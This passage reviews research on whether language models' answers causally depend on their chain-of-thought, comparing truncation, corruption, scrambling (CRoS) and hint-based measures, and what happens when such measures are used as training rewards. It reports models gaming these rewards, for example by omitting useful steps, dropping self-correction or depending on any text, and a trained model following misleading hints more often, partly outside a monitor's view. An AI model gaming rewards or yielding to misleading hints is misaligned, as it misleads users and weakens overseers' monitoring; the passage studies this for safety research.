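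**Corruption and truncation.** The two tests can give opposite results for the same model. In this made-up example, the numbers are probabilities of the right answer:

| Model | Before reasoning | After its own reasoning | After corrupted reasoning | CIR | Effect of corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer but follows bad steps | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0 | 68% |
| Needs the steps but repairs errors | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Above 0 | 0% |

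If the 3B model can often answer correctly without its reasoning but still follows incorrect steps when they are present, corrupting the steps would often change its answers even where truncating them would not. This could explain part of the conflict, but it is a less likely explanation for the matrix problems, where the reasoning contains few intermediate results to corrupt.

Fu and colleagues' classification gives effects of 28% and 94% the same arrow if both are significant. Yu and colleagues' scores preserve such differences, but their count of tasks where CIR fell does not, since a fall from 0.04 to 0.02 counts as much as one from 0.40 to 0.05. Counting can therefore exaggerate the disagreement, but a CIR near zero does not show strong dependence, however the tasks are counted.

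The different meanings of improvement probably explain most of the disagreement about RLVR, and the tasks and training data most of the low CIR scores. Testing this would require applying all the measures to the same checkpoints. One could train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct once on varied math problems and once on matrix problems alone, then test both versions on both kinds of problems. Each explanation predicts something different:

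| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Different meanings of improvement | The effect of hints falls, while CIR and the effect of corruption stay about the same |
| Kind of task | Both versions depend on their reasoning for math but not for matrix problems |
| Narrow training | On matrix problems, the version trained on them depends less on its reasoning than the version trained on math |
| Different interventions | For the same version and task, corruption has a large effect but CIR is near zero |

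Repeating the experiment with the 7B model would show how much starting competence matters. Measuring each version's accuracy without reasoning would help distinguish a model that doesn't need its steps from one that repairs them. Each training run would need to be repeated with several random seeds.

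## Rewarding causal dependence during training

If rewarding right answers doesn't make a model use its reasoning, developers can teach it useful steps before RLVR or add a reward for answers that depend on the steps it writes. Yu and colleagues tried both with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

### Worked solutions before RLVR

Yu and colleagues took eight tasks on which ordinary RLVR had left the model's CIR and SR near zero, such as rotating a matrix, counting the ones in a binary number and solving small sudoku puzzles. They instructed OpenAI's o3-mini to write worked solutions that explained each step as if teaching a student. They then fine-tuned the model on up to 512 of these solutions before running RLVR. They left out the final answers during fine-tuning so that the model would learn how to work through the tasks, not their answers.

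| Worked solutions | CIR after RLVR | SR after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose when there were enough solutions. Two examples can hardly teach a task, so they probably changed the kind of text the model wrote, giving RLVR some correct working to reinforce.

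In one text written after the fine-tuning, the model reverses the rows of a small matrix, cuts it down to two columns and gets the rows 5 8 and 6 7. In the last line, it miscopies the first row as 5 5, an error a reader can find in seconds. Before the fine-tuning, the model only listed the operations, so a reader had no intermediate results to check.

### CIR and SR as rewards

The second remedy needs no stronger model to write solutions. Yu and colleagues added one of the two scores to the reward for the answer:

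$$r = r_{\text{answer}} + \alpha\,\text{SR} \qquad \text{or} \qquad r = r_{\text{answer}} + \beta\,\text{CIR}$$

Weights of 1 gave the best trade-off. Rewarding one score generally raised the other, and final accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary RLVR. Three more runs with the CIR reward also ended at about the same accuracy as ordinary RLVR, which learned faster at first. On tasks the model almost always got wrong at first, neither reward reliably helped, since neither contains information about how to solve the task.

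The SR reward could encourage a model to copy the question into its reasoning. But copying can't explain the whole gain, because SR−, the stricter score that guards against it, also rose.

A more serious weakness is that the formulas add the bonus to wrong answers as well as right ones. With a weight of 1, a wrong answer with a CIR of 0.6 receives a reward of 0.6. If every attempt at a question fails, ordinary GRPO provides no training signal, but adding the bonus reinforces the failed attempts with the highest CIR.

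One published sample looks like a result of this. The task is to find the fewest swaps that make a string of ones and zeros alternate. The model trained with CIR wrote two lists of about 20 three-digit numbers, with no visible relation to the string, and answered 557. Nobody could predict 557 from the preceding text, so the sample should have a high CIR. Yu and colleagues say their samples show more task-specific steps, but that fits the matrix task better, where the model began writing out a matrix after each operation.

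### The argument for scrambling

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *CRoS* that truncating the reasoning or inserting errors changes the information in it, so a high score might reflect the lost or false information rather than reliance on the reasoning. They propose changing only the order of the steps.

This objection to the measurements is only partly convincing. If an answer changes because information is missing from the reasoning, the answer did depend on that information. The objection is stronger against using these measures as rewards, because a model can raise a truncation score by leaving useful information out of its reasoning. Its answer at every cut point is then closer to a guess and more likely to change.

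Yu, Chen and colleagues found signs of this when they trained Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google. Compared with ordinary RLVR, the CIR reward cut the average length of the model's reasoning from 1,890 tokens to 316, and the share of steps that a judge model rated as informative from 52% to 31%. A reward for changing the answer when someone inserts a mistake reduced the share of texts with signs of self-correction, such as the word "wait", from 18% to 12%. A model that never checks its work is more likely to carry an inserted mistake through to its answer.

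They also inserted a sentence that gives away the answer at different points in the reasoning. Depending on the position, the early-answering score ranged from 0.25 to 0.68, the inserted-mistakes score from 0.36 to 0.54, and the CRoS score only from 0.07 to 0.12. But the scores have different scales, and in relative terms the CRoS score varied slightly more than the inserted-mistakes score. A truncation score such as early answering also should change when the answer becomes available earlier.

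### How CRoS works

CRoS treats each non-empty line as a step. For each text, it draws two random orders that differ enough from the original, as judged by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. Orders with a τ of at most 0.3 qualify. A frozen copy of the model from before RLVR then reads the question with each version of the reasoning. Let ℓ be the average log-probability that this copy gives the tokens of the original answer, s the original reasoning and s̃ a scrambled version. With M scrambled versions, the score is

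$$F = \ell(s) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell(\tilde{s}_j)$$

Suppose a one-token answer has probability 0.9 after the original reasoning, and 0.6 and 0.3 after the two scrambled versions. The log-probabilities are −0.11, −0.51 and −1.20, so F is about 0.75.

The size of F varies a lot between questions, so the reward uses ranks. Among the n correct attempts at a question, the one with the k-th lowest score receives

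$$R_{\text{CRoS}} = \lambda\left(\frac{2(k-1)}{n-1} - 1\right), \qquad \lambda = 0.3$$

With five correct attempts, this adds −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3 to the reward of 1 for a right answer. Wrong answers get no bonus, which avoids the problem with the earlier formulas. But ranking spreads the rewards by the same amount even when the five scores are almost identical and their differences may be noise.

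### Results on Gemma-3-4B

Yu, Chen and colleagues trained the model on two kinds of puzzle, one about family and work relationships and one about filling in a grid of numbers. They gave bonuses based on the earlier measures, but only for correct answers. They then tested the model on new puzzles of both kinds and on five unseen tasks where reasoning helps. The table shows percentages. The larger test has 500 questions per task instead of 100.

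| Reward | Trained tasks | Unseen tasks | Unseen tasks, larger test | Hints acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 2.0 | 37.0 | 35.9 | 20.2 |
| Right answers only | 34.5 | 41.8 | 43.6 | 18.8 |
| + early answering | 33.0 | 34.2 | 34.3 | 4.8 |
| + CIR | 32.5 | 34.2 | 35.4 | 10.7 |
| + inserted mistakes | 34.5 | 43.0 | 41.9 | 16.1 |
| + SR | 31.0 | 43.8 | 40.6 | 13.3 |
| + CRoS | 34.5 | 46.8 | 44.9 | 34.0 |

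The CIR reward reduced accuracy only slightly on the trained tasks, which agrees with what Yu and colleagues found when they trained and tested on the same task. The larger loss was on unseen tasks, which Yu and colleagues didn't test, but it depended on the training data. When Yu, Chen and colleagues trained only on the number grids, the CIR model scored 43.4% on unseen tasks, compared with 39.2% for the model rewarded only for right answers.

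CRoS scored highest on the unseen tasks in both tests, but its lead over the ordinary reward fell from 5.0 points in the smaller test to 1.3 in the larger one. With 2,500 questions, sampling error alone could produce a difference of that size. In other experiments, the lead was 2.0 points for a 12-billion-parameter model, 5.8 points for training on number grids alone and 0.2 points for training on five games. CRoS probably helps accuracy, but I expect a gain closer to two points than five.

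The comparison with CIR is also uneven, because the main results use ranks for CRoS and raw scores for CIR. When CIR used the same ranking and weight as CRoS, its accuracy on unseen tasks rose from 34.2% to 39.4%. With raw scores and a weight of 1, CRoS reached 41.2%, slightly below the ordinary reward. So the ranking matters a great deal, although CRoS beat CIR with both ranks and raw scores.

Yu, Chen and colleagues also report that CRoS improves reasoning. They count an attempt as successful only if a judge model accepts both the answer and the reasoning. On single attempts, 19.4% succeeded with CRoS, compared with 18.8% with the ordinary reward. But CRoS also produced more right answers, and the share of right answers with acceptable reasoning was about 42% before training and after training with either reward. This suggests that CRoS made right answers more common without making the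 reasoning behind them more reliable.

### More open about hints and easier to mislead

The largest gain was in acknowledging hints. The researchers took questions that a model answered correctly, added a hint toward a wrong answer, and looked at the cases in which the model switched to that answer. With CRoS, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning in 34.0% of these cases, compared with 20.2% for the untrained model, the next best. Under a stricter rule that required the model to name the source of the hint, the rates were 26.0% with CRoS and 13.3% for the next best model.

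The model trained with CRoS also followed hints more often. Its sycophancy score, averaged over the same four kinds of hint, was 0.218, the worst of all the models. The untrained model scored 0.106, and the model trained with the ordinary reward scored 0.139. If this score is the share of questions on which the hint changed the answer, multiplying it by the share of cases without an acknowledgment gives a rough estimate of how often a hint changed the answer without being acknowledged. The result is 8% of questions before training, 11% with the ordinary reward and 14% with CRoS. With CRoS, a monitor would therefore catch a larger share of the influenced answers but also miss more of them in total.

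In one example, the problem was to find the chance of exactly two heads in six coin flips. The CRoS model correctly calculated 0.234375. It then wrote that the metadata suggested 0.24609375, tried to make its calculation match, and gave the wrong number. The model trained with inserted mistakes wrote only that 15 × 0.25 × 0.0625 equals 0.24609375. The CRoS text is much more useful to a monitor, but both models give the user the same wrong answer.

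The CRoS model also refused to answer unanswerable questions less often. Yu, Chen and colleagues suggest that this may be an inherent result of rewarding causal dependence, since a model that relies on its reasoning will carry whatever appears there into its answer. The ideal chain does allow a hint to affect the answer through the reasoning. But the experiment doesn't distinguish their explanation from others, such as the possibility that CRoS favors texts that build toward a definite answer.

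### What the scrambled score measures

An answer can depend on reasoning whose order doesn't matter. Suppose three lines give the prices of apples, pears and plums, and the answer is their sum. Deleting a line would change the answer, but reordering the lines would not, so F would be close to zero.

This also happens with much longer reasoning. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) gave three models their own reasoning with the lines shuffled and made them answer immediately.

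| Task and model | Original order | Lines shuffled | No reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition math, OLMo-3.1-32B | 78.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Competition math, GPT-OSS-120B | 91.3% | 90.9% | 4.0% |
| Competition math, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.7% | 89.7% | 0.0% |
| Programming, OLMo-3.1-32B | 55.9% | 46.3% | 7.6% |
| Programming, GPT-OSS-120B | 50.3% | 43.4% | 21.8% |
| Programming, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.5% | 61.0% | 0.0% |

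On the math problems, the models needed the reasoning to get nearly every right answer, but its order mattered little. Copying a stated answer can't fully explain this. When Chen and colleagues masked the answer wherever it appeared, GPT-OSS-120B still got 73.3% right with the reasoning in its original order and 71.3% after shuffling. F could be above zero even in such cases, because an answer can become less probable without changing. But a low F is poor evidence that a model ignores its reasoning.

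Order can also carry information, as the programming results suggest. If the lines read "the total is now 12", "the total is now 17" and "the total is now 9", the last total is the answer. After shuffling, no reader could tell which total is final. Scrambling therefore has a version of the problem that CRoS is meant to solve. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) found something similar in training. Models trained on shuffled steps wrote long texts with many of the usual reasoning words, but their accuracy fell sharply.

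A model could exploit this by writing unlabeled running totals or by breaking sentences across several lines. Either would make scrambling more destructive without making the answer depend more on the reasoning. Yu, Chen and colleagues don't report such behavior, and the CRoS texts look fairly normal in length and content.

The third difficulty is that the score comes from the frozen copy and depends only on the text and the answer. If the model in training ignored its reasoning but wrote the same text, it would get the same reward. F therefore measures how well the ordered text supports the answer when the frozen copy reads it, which makes it more like SR than CIR.

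Using a frozen reader makes sense because it prevents the model in training from raising its reward by becoming less certain whenever its reasoning looks disturbed. After only 300 training steps, the trained model may also still read reasoning in much the same way as the frozen reader. Truncation and corruption tests on the trained model would be an easy way to check this, but the paper's evaluation covers accuracy, judged reasoning, hints and refusals instead.

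### When the measure becomes the target

*Why2Speak* describes a failed attempt to reward a model for making decisions that depend on its reasoning. The model had to decide whether to speak up in a group conversation, and a correct decision earned a 30% bonus if truncating the reasoning would have changed it. The paper explains the failure by Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

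The researchers then used a test that was not part of the reward. Before this training, replacing all of the reasoning with neutral filler changed 40.3% of decisions, while cutting it in half changed 27.7%. The difference of 12.6 points estimates how much the content of the first half mattered. After training, the difference was 6.3, 8.0 and 11.0 points in three runs with the bonus, and −7.0, 4.6 and 11.0 points in three runs without it. None of the six runs exceeded the original model's difference, and runs with the same reward differed more than the two rewards did on average. A likely explanation is that a model can earn the bonus by depending on the presence of reasoning text, whatever its content.

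It is therefore important to evaluate a model with a measure other than the one used to train it. *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity* (Akter, 2025) trained models to change their answers when an operator in the reasoning changes, such as a plus to a minus, and measured faithfulness by how sensitive the answers were to such edits. A higher score shows that the training worked, but it is weak evidence that the models rely more on their reasoning in other ways. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reserves six kinds of cue for testing, which can expose a model that has only learned to mention the kinds of cue it saw in training.

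Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the most systematic comparison, in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. They trained three small models to prefer reasoning that scored well on one measure, then tested them on others. Among four measures that edit the reasoning text, training on one improved another in 96 of 144 comparisons. The clearest conflict was that training models to respond to inserted mistakes made their answers less stable under harmless paraphrases in 8 of 12 cases. A model that reacts to every change in its reasoning will score well on the measure that inserts mistakes and badly on the one that paraphrases.

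Training on a measure that works by having the model unlearn individual reasoning steps transferred more consistently, with gains in 47 of 55 comparisons. Sun and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions. They note that unlearning is hard to apply to math because suppressing a number or operator could damage unrelated calculations.

The best held-out test depends on how a model could earn the reward without better reasoning:

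| Rewarded measure | Possible way to exploit it | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|
| CIR or early answering | Leave out useful steps or delay the answer | SR, and accuracy on unseen tasks |
| SR | Write a clear argument without using it | CIR, or corrupted steps |
| Inserted mistakes | Stop checking and correcting | Recovery from errors, and paraphrases |
| Truncation without a control | Depend on the presence of any text | Neutral filler |
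| CRoS | Write lines that make sense only in sequence | Deleted lines, read by the trained model |

Every evaluation should include a wrong hint, with separate figures for how often the model follows it and how often it admits to doing so, because CRoS raised both. Developers also must not use the tests to choose settings. Yu and colleagues picked their reward weights partly by comparing CIR and SR, which is a mild form of optimization. A developer who tries twenty settings and keeps the one with the best filler result can no longer use the filler test as independent evidence.
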